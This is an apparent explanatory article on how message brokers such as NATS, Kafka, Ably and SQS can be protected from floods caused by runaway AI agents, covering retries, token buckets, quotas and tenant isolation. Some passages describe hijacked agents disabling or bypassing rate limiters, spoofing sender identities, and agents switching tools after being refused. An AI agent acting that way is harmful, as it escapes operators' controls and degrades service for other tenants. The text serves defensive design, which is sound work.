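Agents can also do lasting damage by failing to delete what they create. Synadia's *NATS Meta State Growth* gives a default warning threshold of 5,000 copies of streams and consumers. If an agent creates a stream and a consumer for every task, keeps three copies of each, and never deletes them, each task adds six copies. At one task a second, the agent passes the threshold in 14 minutes. Beyond that point, elections and requests get slower, and memory use grows on every server that runs JetStream. The servers also periodically save snapshots of the whole record, and Synadia warns that the leader may miss its heartbeats if a snapshot coincides with a burst of requests.

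NATS has since reduced the problem. According to its changelog, version 2.14 puts requests for information in a separate queue, with lower priority than requests to create, change or delete something. A dashboard that sends too many of these information requests should therefore no longer delay a tenant who needs a new stream. The change helps less when a tenant also needs information, and it doesn't protect against an agent that creates consumers in a loop.

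NATS version 2.15, released on 17 September 2026 according to NATS's *Find release information*, did not remove the bottleneck. The NATS maintainers describe it as a reliability release with few new features. Its main change is to how NATS scales streams, moves them between servers and removes servers from a cluster. Synadia's *NATS Server 2.15* (2026) reports that the old method could lose data. These changes to the control plane don't spread its work over several leaders, and NATS's *Raft and leaders* still describes one server that holds meta leadership.

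The reference for version 2.15 also shows that overload remains possible. If too many requests are waiting, the server drops them and sends a notice to the operator's system account. According to NATS's *API Limit Reached*, the notice includes the server's name and the number of dropped requests. It doesn't include the accounts that sent them, so an operator has to look elsewhere to find the application responsible. Synadia suggests comparing the request totals that the server keeps for each account, and notes that NATS has no built-in limit on how many of these requests an account may make.

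### When a flood outlasts its cause

The recovery time of 3 hours 10 minutes applies only if no one republishes a task while waiting. But a planning agent that gets no answer within a minute or so will often publish its task again, and these repeats can keep the consumers overloaded long after the operator has stopped the runaway agent.

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues named this kind of breakdown a *metastable failure* in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A trigger overloads a system, and the overload creates enough extra work to sustain itself after the trigger has gone. Retries are the standard example. They distinguish a stable system, which recovers by itself, from a vulnerable one, which works normally until a large enough trigger occurs. Operators often run systems in the vulnerable state on purpose, because the spare capacity needed for stability costs more.

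The flooded tenant on the example platform may be vulnerable in this sense. Normally its consumers answer quickly, so producers don't repeat messages and the consumers easily handle the 250 that arrive each second. After the flood, a new task waits more than an hour. If producers repeat every message once, 500 messages a second arrive but consumers can handle only 400, so the backlog grows by 100 a second even though the runaway agent is gone. The backlog stops shrinking at 60 repeats for every 100 original messages, since 250 × 1.6 = 400. Most messages on the platform are not tasks and would not be repeated, but even if only one in ten is a task, six repeats of each task are enough to stop the backlog from shrinking.

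The consumers also waste much of their effort because they handle the oldest messages first, including tasks that the planner has already given up on or sent again. They can work at full capacity for hours and produce almost nothing that anyone is still waiting for.

Failures of this type are fairly common in large systems. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 cases at 11 organisations, found by searching public incident reports. It attributes at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to metastable failure, and retries helped sustain more than half of the cases studied. Companies choose which incident reports to publish, so these figures show that the problem recurs but not how often.

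Amazon's DynamoDB database had an outage in September 2015. According to Amazon's account, a brief network fault at 2:19 in the morning cut some storage servers off from an internal service that keeps track of which data each server is responsible for. When the network recovered, many servers requested this information at once. The responses took too long, so the servers stopped accepting customers' requests and tried again. By 2:37, about 55% of customers' requests were failing. Engineers tried to add capacity to the internal service, but it was too busy to process their administrative commands. At 5:06 they paused the requests to it, which let them add capacity. Most customers had normal service again by 7:10, hours after the network fault had ended.

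The flooded broker's operator would face a similar choice. Stopping the runaway agent is necessary but may not be enough. If producers repeat every message once, the backlog shrinks only when they publish fewer than 200 original messages a second, so the operator would have to hold back more than a fifth of the tenant's normal work. Turning off the repeats would restore the spare capacity of 150 messages a second, but the wait would again be up to three hours. Deleting the whole backlog would end the overload almost immediately but would also delete real tasks, although the planners may have sent many of them again by then.

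## How do publish limits for each agent work, and which brokers enforce them?

A publish limit caps how much one agent may publish in a given time. Even a generous limit would have kept the 3,000-message flood on the example platform small, because a normal agent there publishes only 5 messages a second. Kafka has had such limits for years. NATS probably has none for individual agents, so its operators have to put a limiter between the agents and the broker. Any limiter must be able to identify which agent sent a message, and it does little against an attacker who can disable or bypass it.

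### How a token bucket works

The usual algorithm is the *token bucket*. The limiter gives each agent a bucket that holds up to b tokens and starts full. New tokens arrive at a steady rate of r per second, and any that don't fit are lost. When the agent publishes a message, the limiter takes these steps:

1. It adds the tokens that have arrived since the last message, up to the maximum of b.
2. If the bucket now holds at least one token, it removes one and lets the message through.
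3. Otherwise it delays, rejects or drops the message.

In any period of t seconds, at most b + rt messages get through. The bucket holds at most b tokens when the period begins, at most rt more arrive during it, and each message uses one.

Suppose r is 20 and b is 100 on the example platform. The runaway agent can then get at most 100 + 20 × 600 = 12,100 messages through in 10 minutes, instead of 1,800,000. The tenant's other 49 agents publish 245 messages a second, so its consumers receive 265 a second in the long run, which is below the 400 they can handle. They clear the initial burst of 100 in less than a second, and no lasting backlog builds up.

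These numbers don't suit every agent. One that streams its answer at 30 messages a second uses 10 more tokens a second than it gets, so its bucket is empty after 10 seconds and a third of the later chunks have to wait. The operator could raise r as far as 155 and the consumers would still keep up with one runaway agent. But with a higher limit, the consumers can handle fewer runaway agents at once, even if each stays within it.

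A rate limit doesn't stop slow loops. The agent that ran up the $50,000 bill would have stayed within even a limit of 5 a second. Stopping it would have required a cap on the total, such as a fixed budget for each task.

Fan-out also weakens the limit, since 20 messages a second to a topic with 1,000 subscribers still cause 20,000 deliveries a second. A limiter can allow for this by deducting more tokens for a message with many recipients.

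### Kafka's quotas

Kafka can limit a client's traffic in two ways, according to *Kafka Quotas*, a guide from Confluent, which sells a commercial version of Kafka. The byte-rate quota caps the bytes a client may send or fetch per second. The request quota caps the share of the broker's thread time, roughly its processor time, that the client's requests may take. A quota of 100% means one whole thread, so a broker with eight I/O threads and three network threads has a total of 1,100%, and a client with a quota of 50% can use about 1/22 of that. The request quota catches clients that send huge numbers of tiny requests, which add up to few bytes but a lot of work.

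Red Hat's *KafkaUserQuotas schema reference* lists another quota, which limits how many partitions clients may create or change per second. Kafka divides each topic into partitions, so this quota protects the control plane from an agent that keeps creating topics.

Kafka slows down clients that exceed their quota rather than rejecting their requests. When a request takes a client over its quota, the broker processes the request, works out how long the client must wait to bring its average back down, and sends that delay in its reply. It then *mutes* the connection, processing nothing more from it until the delay is over. Newer client libraries also stop sending during that time. An old or hostile client may keep sending, but its requests wait until the delay ends.

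The delay is the excess divided by the permitted rate. In an example from the vendor AxonOps, a client limited to 10 megabytes a second sends 15 in one second and has to wait half a second, which brings its average down to the limit. If the runaway agent's quota were 40 kilobytes a second, or 20 ordinary messages, sending 3,000 messages in one second would delay it by 149 seconds.

The long-run average is the same as with a token bucket, but bursts are limited less strictly because the broker still processes the request that exceeds the quota. Apache Kafka's *KIP-219*, a design document for the quotas, lists this as a known weakness. An attacker could probably exploit it by opening a new connection for every request, since the broker processes one request on each new connection before muting it. Operators who rely on these quotas should therefore also limit connections.

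#### A quota on each broker

Each broker in a cluster applies the byte-rate quota separately. Confluent explains that a cluster-wide quota would require the brokers to share their counts, which is hard to get right.

Suppose the example platform moved to a Kafka cluster and gave each agent 40 kilobytes a second on every broker. An agent that published to topics on eight brokers could send 160 messages a second. Added to the other agents' 245 messages a second, that is more than the tenant's consumers can handle. The operator could divide the quota by eight, but an agent whose topics are all on one broker could then send only 2.5 messages a second, half of what it normally needs.

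#### Messages or bytes?

Kafka's byte-rate quota limits bytes per second, not the number of messages. A quota of 40 kilobytes a second allows 20 messages of 2 kilobytes each second, or 400 messages of 100 bytes, and 400 extra messages a second would overwhelm the tenant's consumers. Kafka's request quota may not help, because a producer can pack many messages into one request.

A limit on the number of messages alone doesn't protect against large ones, because a message with a large document attached counts the same as any other. To protect both the disks and the consumers, an operator needs to limit both messages and bytes. A token-bucket limiter can easily do this by keeping one bucket for messages and another for bytes, and letting a message through only if both have enough tokens.

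### NATS and other brokers

In December 2025, GitHub user willyaako proposed a publish limit for NATS in issue 7591, *Native Ingress Rate Limiting for JetStream Stream*. It would let an operator limit the number of messages per second for each stream. The server would check a token bucket before storing a message. If the bucket was empty, the server would return an error to producers that expected a receipt and silently drop messages from those that didn't. NATS can already cap a stream's size, but willyaako points out that a fast producer causes heavy disk and memory use even if the stream stays within that cap.

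According to NATS's release notes, version 2.11 lets the operator cap the number of messages and bytes waiting to enter a stream. Beyond that cap, the server returns error 429, "Too Many Requests", if the producer has given a reply address. The cap protects the server's memory but doesn't limit any particular agent.

The proposed limit wouldn't do so either, because it applies to a stream and would limit a single agent only if that agent had a stream to itself. Suppose all 50 agents of a tenant publish to one stream with a limit of 1,000 messages a second. The runaway agent sends 3,000 a second and the other 49 send 245 between them, so the server accepts only 31% of the total. If it treats all messages alike, the healthy agents lose more than two thirds of theirs. The consumers also fall behind, because the server accepts 1,000 messages a second and they can handle only 400.

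The proposal had no assignee or milestone when willyaako made it, and later releases don't seem to have adopted it. *NATS Server 2.14 Release* (van Veen, Twigg and Sciascia, 2026) announces a new way to publish in batches that slows each producer to a speed the server can handle. Without it, just two clients that each upload a 1-gigabyte file at full speed can cause trouble. But the producer has to choose this mode, and a faulty program can keep publishing the old way. Version 2.15, the latest, mainly improves reliability. The limits in NATS's reference pages include ceilings on unconfirmed messages and replicated streams, and NATS's *jetstream* adds ceilings on each account's streams and consumers. These limits cap how much may exist at one time, not how fast an agent may publish.

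Other brokers differ widely in how they control flow. Al-Manasrah and colleagues found two basic methods, rate-based and credit-based, in broker versions from about 2021. A rate-based system sets the speed at which messages can be sent, as a token bucket does. In a credit-based system, the receiver lets the sender send a set number of messages, and the sender must then wait until the receiver allows more.

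RabbitMQ's internal credit system slows down a connection that publishes faster than the queues can take in messages. The 3,000-message flood might never trigger this, because it overloads only the consumers, not the broker. Pulsar can cap the messages and bytes per second that a topic accepts, and all producers on the topic share the cap. EMQX, an MQTT broker, can set a message rate and a byte rate for each connected client. Redpanda, a Kafka-compatible broker, has client quotas like Kafka's and a limit for each broker as a whole, according to its *About Client Throughput Quotas*.

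| Broker | What it can limit | Who shares the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Kafka | Bytes per second and thread time, on each broker | All connections of one user, one client ID, or a combination of the two |
| NATS | Messages and bytes waiting to enter a stream | All producers on the stream |
| Pulsar | Messages and bytes per second | All producers on the topic |
| RabbitMQ | No set rate, but it slows a connection when queues fall behind | One connection |
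| EMQX | Messages and bytes per second | One connected client |

### Limiters outside the broker

If the broker has no suitable limit, the operator can add one to the agent's *runtime*, the software that runs the model and its tools. The operator can also put the limit in a *sidecar proxy*, a small program that runs beside each agent and relays its traffic, or in a *gateway*, which relays traffic for many agents from one shared server.

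Microsoft's *Tutorial 14 — Kill Switch & Rate Limiting* explains the rate limiters in the company's Agent Governance Toolkit. The runtime limiter gives each agent a token bucket whose refill rate and size depend on how far the operator trusts the agent. A new or untrusted agent gets 5 requests a second and a burst of 10. Most agents get 20 a second and a burst of 40, and programs that run the infrastructure get 100 a second and a burst of 200. A request can use more than one token, so an operator could make a message that goes to many subscribers use more of them.

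A limiter in the runtime takes few resources and works well against honest mistakes, as long as the agent's messages pass through it. But if the agent starts a program that opens its own connection to the broker, that program's messages bypass the limiter. A hijacked agent that can run code may also be able to change the limiter's settings or shut it down. For this reason, willyaako rejects client-side throttling for untrusted programs.

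A sidecar or a gateway can stop such a program only if the network blocks direct connections from the agent to the broker and the proxy keeps the broker's password or key where the agent can't read it. A sidecar on the agent's machine is less secure in this respect than a gateway on another machine, because an agent that takes over its machine may take over the sidecar too.

willyaako objects that a proxy adds significant delay and more software to maintain. The delay matters for a broker that carries fast ordinary traffic, but much less for agents, which wait far longer for their models. At EdgeCitadel's timings, even a proxy that doubled the messaging time would add at most half a percent to each hop. Maintenance is the stronger objection. A gateway is one more server that can fail, and when it fails, its agents can't publish at all.

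*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway for agents that use an application's tools over the web. Its threat model includes an attacker who controls the agent's runtime and has valid credentials. For every request, the gateway checks the credential, applies any restrictions on network addresses, and then applies the rate limit before it works out what the agent may do. Requests over the limit therefore don't reach the later checks, which use more resources. OpenPort requires rate limits but only recommends separate quotas for each tool and tenant.

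OpenPort's design carries over well to brokers, though it isn't a broker protocol. It also deals with the easily overlooked problem that logging every refusal can turn a flood of requests into a flood of log entries. Zhu and colleagues require a log entry for each refused request that is authenticated, but let the gateway merely count requests without a valid credential. On a broker, 3,000 refusals a second from a known agent would still mean 3,000 log entries a second, so an operator might prefer a running total for known agents too.

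A large platform will need several copies of its gateway, which brings back the problem with Kafka's quotas. If there are eight copies and each keeps its own buckets, an agent that spreads its messages across all of them gets eight times its limit. The operator can send all of an agent's messages to one copy, or let the copies share their counts, though sharing adds a delay to each message.

Microsoft's toolkit also has a limiter for shared services, with a token bucket for each agent and a global bucket for all agents. Each request needs a token from both. The default global rate is 100 requests a second, so on the example platform, where agents together normally publish 5,000 messages a second, the limiter would refuse 98% of normal traffic. An operator has to measure normal traffic before installing such a limiter.

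### How does the limiter know which agent is publishing?

A limit for each agent is only as reliable as the broker's method of identifying that agent. Kafka's first quotas applied to the client ID, which a client can set to anything, as Apache Kafka's later proposal for secure quotas notes. A runaway program could get a fresh quota each time it connected with a new ID. Kafka therefore added quotas for authenticated users.

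Each agent needs its own credential as well as authentication, because all connections in a Kafka quota group share one quota. If a tenant's 50 agents log in as one user, a runaway agent uses up the shared quota, and the limit then cuts off the other 49. Issuing separate credentials need not be laborious, even on a platform with many short-lived agents, because the platform can issue one when it starts each agent, and Kafka can apply a default quota to every user that has no quota of its own.

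Many agent systems put the sender's name inside the message, which is useful for tracing but is not a safe basis for publish limits. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, using a home where three agents controlled lights and switches through an MQTT broker. All 100 ordinary commands they checked carried complete sender details, but the broker also accepted messages with a false sender or none, because it never compared the name with the client that sent the message.

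If a limiter used those names, a hijacked agent could publish under invented ones and never run out of tokens. It could also block another agent by publishing under that agent's name until the agent's bucket was empty. Synadia's *Week of May 2* (2022) suggests that requests to a NATS service carry the client's identity, for example in a header, so that the service can limit each client. The same attacks would be possible there unless something other than the client writes or verifies the header.

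The web component of Microsoft's toolkit also reads the agent's identity from a header. Unless another component has verified the header, an agent can invent a new identity for every request and start each time with a full bucket. The global bucket still protects the service, but requests under false identities can empty it and leave nothing for other agents. Requests without the header all count as coming from one agent, called "anonymous" in the tutorial's example, so the agents that send them share one small allowance.

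*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule in a draft standard for agents that report their condition to a central server, such as whether they are working, waiting or out of budget. The draft recommends a separate token for each agent, and the server must reject any report whose agent name doesn't match the token, except from monitors allowed to report on others. A broker or gateway could apply the same rule by taking the agent's identity from the login and ignoring any name in the message.

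### Delay, reject or drop?

Delaying excess messages, as Kafka does, loses none of them and works even if the producer has no code to handle a refusal. A program that waits for each receipt slows down to the permitted rate. But if a program keeps creating 3,000 messages a second and stores what it can't send, nearly 1.8 million are waiting in the program after 10 minutes. At the permitted 20 a second, sending them would take about 25 hours. Any real tasks from the same agent wait in the same line, so the operator has to stop the program and clear its memory.

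When a broker rejects a message for exceeding the limit, the producer gets an immediate error and has to handle it. The agent's software should do this, not its language model, because errors are a common cause of agent loops, and a model that receives a "too many requests" error may try another tool that publishes to the same broker.

Dropping messages without notice is the simplest method and requires the least work from the broker. It works well for status updates, because the next one soon replaces the lost one, but badly for tasks, because a planner whose task has disappeared will probably publish it again.

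By default, NATS also briefly holds up a fast producer when a consumer can't keep up with delivery. Since version 2.10.26, according to NATS's release notes, an operator can turn this off, and the server then drops the messages for that consumer instead. Holding up the producer protects a slow consumer from losing messages but lets that consumer slow down everyone who depends on the producer.

Some messages should be exempt from the limit or have a separate one. In NATS, a consumer's confirmation is a published message, so a proxy that holds back confirmations along with the excess messages causes redeliveries. The same applies to reports that show an agent is running. An ASP server marks an agent as unreachable if it receives nothing for two and a half times the agent's reporting interval, so a limiter that blocked these reports would make a busy agent look like a crashed one.

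### How refusals turn into retries

A producer that retries refused messages without waiting can create far more traffic than it started with. Suppose an agent has 200 messages to publish at once, and its limit is still 20 a second with a burst of 100. The first 100 go through immediately, and the rest need another 5 seconds. A program that waits 0.05 seconds before each remaining message makes exactly 100 more publish attempts.

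A program that retries immediately, one message at a time, makes an attempt every 5 milliseconds, or 1,000 attempts in 5 seconds, of which 900 fail. If it retries all its waiting messages every 5 milliseconds, it makes about 50,000 attempts to deliver 100 messages. Refusing a message takes less work than storing it, but the limiter still has to receive it, check it and reply. A hundred agents each retrying one message at a time would make 20,000 attempts a second, which is as many messages as the example broker can take in.

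Kafka had this problem before version 2.0, even though it delayed requests and never refused them. Apache Kafka's design document explains that the broker enforced a delay by holding back its reply. If the delay exceeded the producer's timeout, the producer treated it as a network failure, disconnected, and sent the same request again. The broker delayed the second request too, possibly for longer, and the cycle could continue indefinitely while the load on the cluster grew. This happened several times when large data-processing jobs wrote their results to Kafka.

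The solution was to reply at once and state the delay, so that the producer could tell throttling from a failure. Old clients that ignore the stated delay can still time out and reconnect.

On the web, the equivalent is error 429 with a "Retry-After" header that gives the waiting time. Zhu and colleagues require the error, recommend the header, and advise clients to obey the header and ask for updates less often. Gosmar and colleagues also pair the error with the header. The 429 reply from NATS means only that a producer may try again later, so the producer has to choose its own waiting time. A common method is *exponential backoff*, in which the producer doubles its wait after every failure. It should also add a random amount to each wait, because a hundred agents that all wait one second will return together.

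None of this restrains a program that ignores the advice. A limiter can keep its messages out of the streams, but its attempts can still take up connections and network capacity, so the operator has to cut it off. Gosmar and colleagues let an operator revoke a quarantined agent's credential, after which the server rejects everything the agent sends. Microsoft's toolkit has a kill switch that ends the agent and rolls back its unfinished steps, and repeated rate-limit violations are one of the listed reasons for using it. On a broker, the operator should also close the agent's open connections, because a broker that checks credentials only at login will keep accepting messages from a client already connected.

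## How do tenant quotas and isolation confine a flood?

Limits on individual agents do little if an operator sets them too high or if a tenant can start any number of agents. Operators therefore also limit each tenant as a whole. A storage quota keeps one tenant's messages from filling the disk, and a publish cap keeps its agents from using up the broker's capacity to accept messages. Both protect other tenants fairly well, but they tend to block the flooding tenant's other agents along with the runaway one.

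### Separate names on a shared machine

Most brokers can give each tenant a private set of names. NATS does this with accounts. CNCF's *Self-assessment for NATS*, which community members wrote for the foundation that hosts the project, explains that each account has its own namespace. Two tenants can both have a topic called "tasks.review", and neither sees the other's messages unless they arrange to share them. RabbitMQ uses virtual hosts, each with its own queues and permissions, and Pulsar puts the tenant's name in front of every topic name. Separate accounts would have prevented the 43-round loop between one team's support agent and another team's marketing agent.

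Kafka has no built-in separation of this kind, so Confluent added it to Kora, the system behind its hosted Kafka service. The broker takes the tenant's identifier from the login and attaches it to every topic name in a request (Povzner, Mahajan and colleagues, *Kora*, 2023). An agent therefore can't reach another tenant's topics by writing a different name in its messages.

Giving each tenant private names doesn't stop a flood, because all tenants' messages still use the same disks, memory and network links. According to RabbitMQ, "separation of physical resources is not a goal" of virtual hosts, although an operator can limit some resources per virtual host. Even so, a memory alarm blocks producers in every virtual host. In NATS, all accounts depend on one meta leader.

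An operator who creates 20 NATS accounts may separate their names but leave them sharing storage. Synadia's *NATS Unlimited JetStream Account* warns that an account without explicit storage limits can use all the storage the server has set aside for streams. Once that space is full, streams in every account start to reject messages. Accounts often lack these limits because someone copied an example configuration or turned a test system into a production one.

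Each tenant also needs a connection limit. A NATS server accepts 65,536 connections by default, according to *Sizing & resources*, and a retry loop that leaves its connections open could eventually take them all. Since version 2.7, an operator can cap an account's connections, subscriptions and message size in the server's configuration file, according to the *2.7.x release notes*. With a cap of 200 connections, a tenant with 50 agents has four per agent, and a faulty loop can use up only its own tenant's share.

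### What happens when a stream is full

An operator can limit a stream by its size, its number of messages or their age. On the example platform, a tenant's normal traffic reaches 10 gigabytes, or 5 million messages, in about 5.6 hours, so limits set at these three values have the same effect on an ordinary day but very different effects in a flood. The table shows how much disk space one copy of the stream can take up if a program adds 3,000 ordinary messages a second, or 200 documents of 1 megabyte each.

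| Limit on the stream | Normal traffic | With 3,000 extra messages a second | With 200 documents a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes | 10 GB | 10 GB | 10 GB |
| 5 million messages | 10 GB | 10 GB | 2.2 TB |
| 5.6 hours | 10 GB | 130 GB | 4 TB |

Only the limit in bytes protects the disk in all three cases.

When a stream is full, the broker has to delete old messages or reject new ones. NATS deletes the oldest by default. The flood of 3,250 messages a second replaces the whole 10-gigabyte stream in about 26 minutes. The tenant's consumers read 400 messages a second, so they stay ahead of the deletions for about 29 minutes. After that, the broker deletes messages that nobody has read. Consumers get to only 400 of every 3,250, so the tenant loses about 88% of its real messages. The broker had already acknowledged those messages to their producers, so a planner has no sign that its task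 has disappeared.

NATS can instead reject new messages. This works best for a stream that deletes each task once a consumer has confirmed it, because such a stream is nearly empty in normal use. The flood fills it in the same 29 minutes. After that, the broker can accept only 400 messages a second, the rate at which consumers remove them. If it treats all producers alike, honest agents again lose 88% of their messages, but they get an error and can resend the task later. As with rate limits, rejection is therefore usually better for tasks, and deletion for status updates.

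A stream can also have a limit for each of its topics. If every agent publishes to its own topic, a runaway agent fills only its own part of the stream, and the other agents lose no messages.

A smaller quota makes recovery faster. A stream with 5 million unread messages takes more than nine hours to clear after the flood stops, because the consumers have spare capacity for only 150 messages a second. To keep recovery within an hour, the operator would have to limit the stream to 540,000 messages, or about 1.1 gigabytes. But a stream that small would fill up in 36 minutes if the tenant's consumers went down, even without a flood.

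#### Quotas for the whole account

An agent that can create new streams can get around a limit on one stream, so NATS also lets an operator cap an account's total storage and number of streams, and require every stream to have a byte limit. According to Synadia, when an account reaches its storage cap, the server rejects new streams and messages but still lets consumers read. Publishing can resume as old messages expire.

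Copies usually count toward the quota. According to NATS, a 10-gigabyte stream with three copies uses 30 gigabytes of an ordinary account's quota, so a 10-gigabyte quota has room for only about 3.3 gigabytes of messages stored in three copies. An account can also have *tiers*, with a separate limit for each number of copies, and there the 10-gigabyte stream counts as 10 gigabytes.

Lowering a quota during a flood can fail without any obvious sign. According to NATS, a standalone server rejects a new limit if existing streams have already reserved more space than the limit allows. The server still reports that it has loaded the new configuration, and records the error only in its log. It also stops applying new limits at that point, so accounts later in its list don't get theirs. After any such change, the operator should check which limits are in force on the server.

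### A publish cap for the whole tenant

A publish cap limits how fast a tenant publishes, which storage quotas don't do. The cap can use a token bucket, as a limit for one agent does, but all of the tenant's agents share the bucket.

If each tenant on the example platform is capped at 500 messages a second, twice its normal rate, all 20 tenants together can publish at most 10,000 messages a second, half of what the broker can take in. The cap also helps the flooding tenant's own consumers, which receive 500 messages a second instead of 3,250. After 10 minutes, their backlog is 60,000 messages rather than 1,710,000, and they clear it in less than seven minutes instead of more than three hours.

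But the tenant's 3,250 messages a second now exceed its cap of 500. If the limiter treats all messages alike, it rejects 85% of them, and only 38 of the 250 real messages get through each second. The earlier limit of 20 messages a second for each agent solves this by keeping the tenant's total below its cap. An operator needs both this limit, to protect the rest of the tenant, and the tenant's cap, to protect other tenants.

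Few brokers can on their own limit the rates of both an agent and its tenant. NATS account limits do not include a publish rate. Standard Kafka applies only the most specific quota that matches a connection, so it can limit the agent or the tenant but not both. A gateway can easily enforce both limits by keeping one bucket for each agent and another for each tenant.

#### How Ably combines the two limits

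Ably, a company that sells a hosted messaging service, limits both connections and accounts. According to Ably's *Limits*, each connection can publish up to 50 messages a second. Each account is limited to 500, 2,500 or 10,000 messages a second, depending on its plan, though enterprise customers can have this limit removed. The account limit counts messages received as well as published, so it also restricts fan-out.

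The per-connection limit can't protect the service on its own. Even the free plan allows 200 connections, which together could publish 10,000 messages a second, 20 times the account's limit.

If one connection publishes too fast, Ably rejects its excess messages and may close the connection if it goes far over the limit. Ably's help page for this error, *42911*, suggests spreading the messages over more connections. That is sensible advice for an honest customer, but a runaway program could do the same, and then only the account limit would stop it. According to Ably's *42917*, when a whole account publishes too fast, Ably rejects a proportion of all its messages, even those from connections well within their own limits. Honest agents therefore have messages rejected along with the runaway one, as in the example.

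Ably's queues have a similar weakness. All queues in an account share a limit of 50,000 waiting messages, and on the two cheaper plans a producer can add 250 a second. One unread queue can therefore use up the whole account's limit in 200 seconds.

### Promising more than the broker can carry

A cap of 500 messages a second is safe but wasteful, because a tenant with a sudden burst of real work can't use the broker's idle capacity. An operator might raise each cap to 1,500, so that the 20 caps add up to 30,000 messages a second on a broker that can take in 20,000. This overselling works as long as most tenants are quiet. If twelve tenants published at their caps and the other eight published normally, the total would be exactly 20,000, and a thirteenth tenant at its cap would overload the broker. Thirteen unrelated bursts at once are very unlikely, but the failure of a tool that every tenant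 depends on could cause them all.

Operators oversell storage too. Synadia gives conflicting advice on this. It recommends leaving at least 20% of a server's storage unallocated, but says on the same page that the accounts' limits can total 20–30% more than the server has. Leaving storage unallocated seems better for agents, because a full disk affects every account and takes longer to fix than a brief excess of messages.

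An oversold broker needs a way to cope when too many tenants try to use their full quotas at once. Kora hosts thousands of tenants on one cluster and oversells on purpose, because most of them use far less than their maximum. When one of its brokers reaches a safe limit, it lowers the quotas of all its tenants in proportion until their combined traffic fits. On the example platform, if 13 tenants published as fast as they could, the broker would only need to lower every cap from 1,500 to about 1,400 messages a second. The seven quiet tenants, which publish 250 messages a second, would be unaffected. Lowering the caps is much fairer than rejecting the same share of everyone's messages. Kora then moves some of the load to other brokers or, in rare cases, adds new ones.

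Kora also deals with the problem that each Kafka broker enforces its quota separately. Povzner and colleagues first divided each tenant's quota evenly among its brokers, which worked badly for tenants whose traffic went mostly to one broker. Kora's brokers now regularly report each tenant's use to a coordinator, which gives more of the quota to the brokers where the tenant needs it. The brokers also delay throttling until the tenant's use across the whole cluster approaches its quota.

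After this change, the share of tenants that Kora throttled for no more than five minutes a week rose from 99% to over 99.9%. Kora therefore interferes less with normal work, but Povzner and colleagues did not measure how well it contains a flood.

AWS's *AGENTPERF07-BP02 Implement tenant-aware performance isolation and throttling*, a guide for services that run agents for many tenants, also recommends limits that change with the load. It advises operators to throttle tenants at every layer they share, including models, memory and tools, because a few long-running operations can cause trouble without exceeding a request limit. The guide doesn't list message brokers among these layers, but the same reasoning applies to them. It recommends regular tests in which one tenant deliberately overloads the service while the operator measures the effect on the others.

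### Serving the quiet tenants first

A broker can also let a tenant publish without limit but deliver other tenants' messages first. Amazon SQS, a hosted message queue, has done this for tenants that share a queue since July 2025 (AWS, *Amazon SQS introduces fair queues for multi-tenant workloads*, 2025).

According to AWS's *How Amazon SQS fair queues work*, SQS treats a tenant as noisy if it has at least 30 messages in progress (received by consumers but not yet finished) and these make up more than 10% of all messages in progress. A tenant also counts as noisy if its messages have recently taken up more than 10% of the consumers' processing time. This second test is useful for agents, because a few tasks that each need many model calls can occupy a whole group of consumers. While a tenant is noisy, consumers get its messages only when no quiet tenant has any waiting. If several tenants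 are noisy, the one with the fewest messages in progress goes first.

Suppose the 20 tenants on the example platform pool their consumers, which can together handle 8,000 messages a second. One tenant then publishes 6,250 messages a second instead of 250, so 11,000 arrive each second. In an ordinary queue, the backlog grows by 3,000 messages a second, and after 10 minutes every tenant's new messages wait nearly four minutes. In a fair queue, the other 19 tenants' 4,750 messages a second go first. The flooding tenant still gets the remaining capacity of 3,250 a second, about eight times what its own consumers could handle. But pooling requires consumers that are allowed to process any tenant's messages, which is often unacceptable if the messages contain confidential data.

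SQS identifies the tenant by a label that the producer puts on each message, which is no safer than a sender's name inside the message. It also treats each message without a label as a separate tenant, so a runaway program that leaves out the label would look like thousands of tenants sending one message each. The platform should therefore add the label itself.

Fair queues also don't reduce the number of messages. AWS's *Building resilient multi-tenant systems with Amazon SQS fair queues* describes throughput as virtually unlimited, so AWS can accept the whole flood and deliver it later. A company that runs its own broker has limited disk space and would still need quotas.

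Amazon had encountered the problem years earlier in Lambda, its service for running small programs on demand. Brooker (2024), an engineer at AWS, recalls that heavy customers, especially those whose programs kept failing, could fill the shared queues and delay everyone else. Giving each customer a separate queue would prevent this, but the number of queues and the work of checking each one would grow with the number of customers.

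A later post, *SFQ* (Brooker, 2026), explains stochastic fairness queuing, a method from 1990 that needs fewer resources. It assigns each customer to one of a fixed number of queues using a hash, a calculation that spreads customers roughly evenly. A customer may share a queue with a noisy one, so the system changes the assignments from time to time.

### Giving each tenant a few of many servers

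Sharing a queue with a flooding tenant matters less if each tenant has two queues and can use the shorter one. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains the idea with eight workers, which could be servers or queues. If AWS divided them into four fixed pairs, a flood by one customer would affect the quarter of customers assigned to that pair. In *shuffle sharding*, each customer gets a random pair. Eight workers form 28 pairs, so only one customer in 28 shares both workers with the flooding customer.

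However, many more customers share one worker with the flooding customer, and they are safe only if their programs switch to their other worker when the first is slow. The table gives the chances that another customer overlaps with the flooding one when there are eight workers and when there are 100 queues. The 100-queue example comes from *Handling billions of invocations*, Aleksandrov and Pandey's account of how Lambda handles its own queues.

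| | Shares both | Shares one | Shares neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 workers, 2 per customer | 3.6% | 42.9% | 53.6% |
| 100 queues, 2 per customer | 0.02% | 4.0% | 96.0% |

On the example platform, with 20 tenants and eight workers, a flood would therefore reach one of the two workers assigned to each of about eight other tenants. Lambda puts each new request into the shorter of the customer's queues, so it avoids the crowded one. On a broker, this works well for independent tasks but badly for messages that consumers must read in order, because two messages from the same agent may go to different queues.

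Isolation improves quickly as the number of servers grows. Route 53, Amazon's service for internet domain names, assigns each domain to four of 2,048 virtual servers. That gives about 730 billion combinations, enough for AWS to ensure that no two domains share more than two servers. AWS can also move a domain under attack to separate servers. Aleksandrov and Pandey recommend moving a tenant with a sudden spike to its own queue.

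Shuffle sharding needs some spare capacity, because the remaining workers must take over the displaced load. Brooker notes that it also works only if few customers are noisy at the same time. With eight workers, four flooding tenants whose pairs don't overlap can occupy them all.

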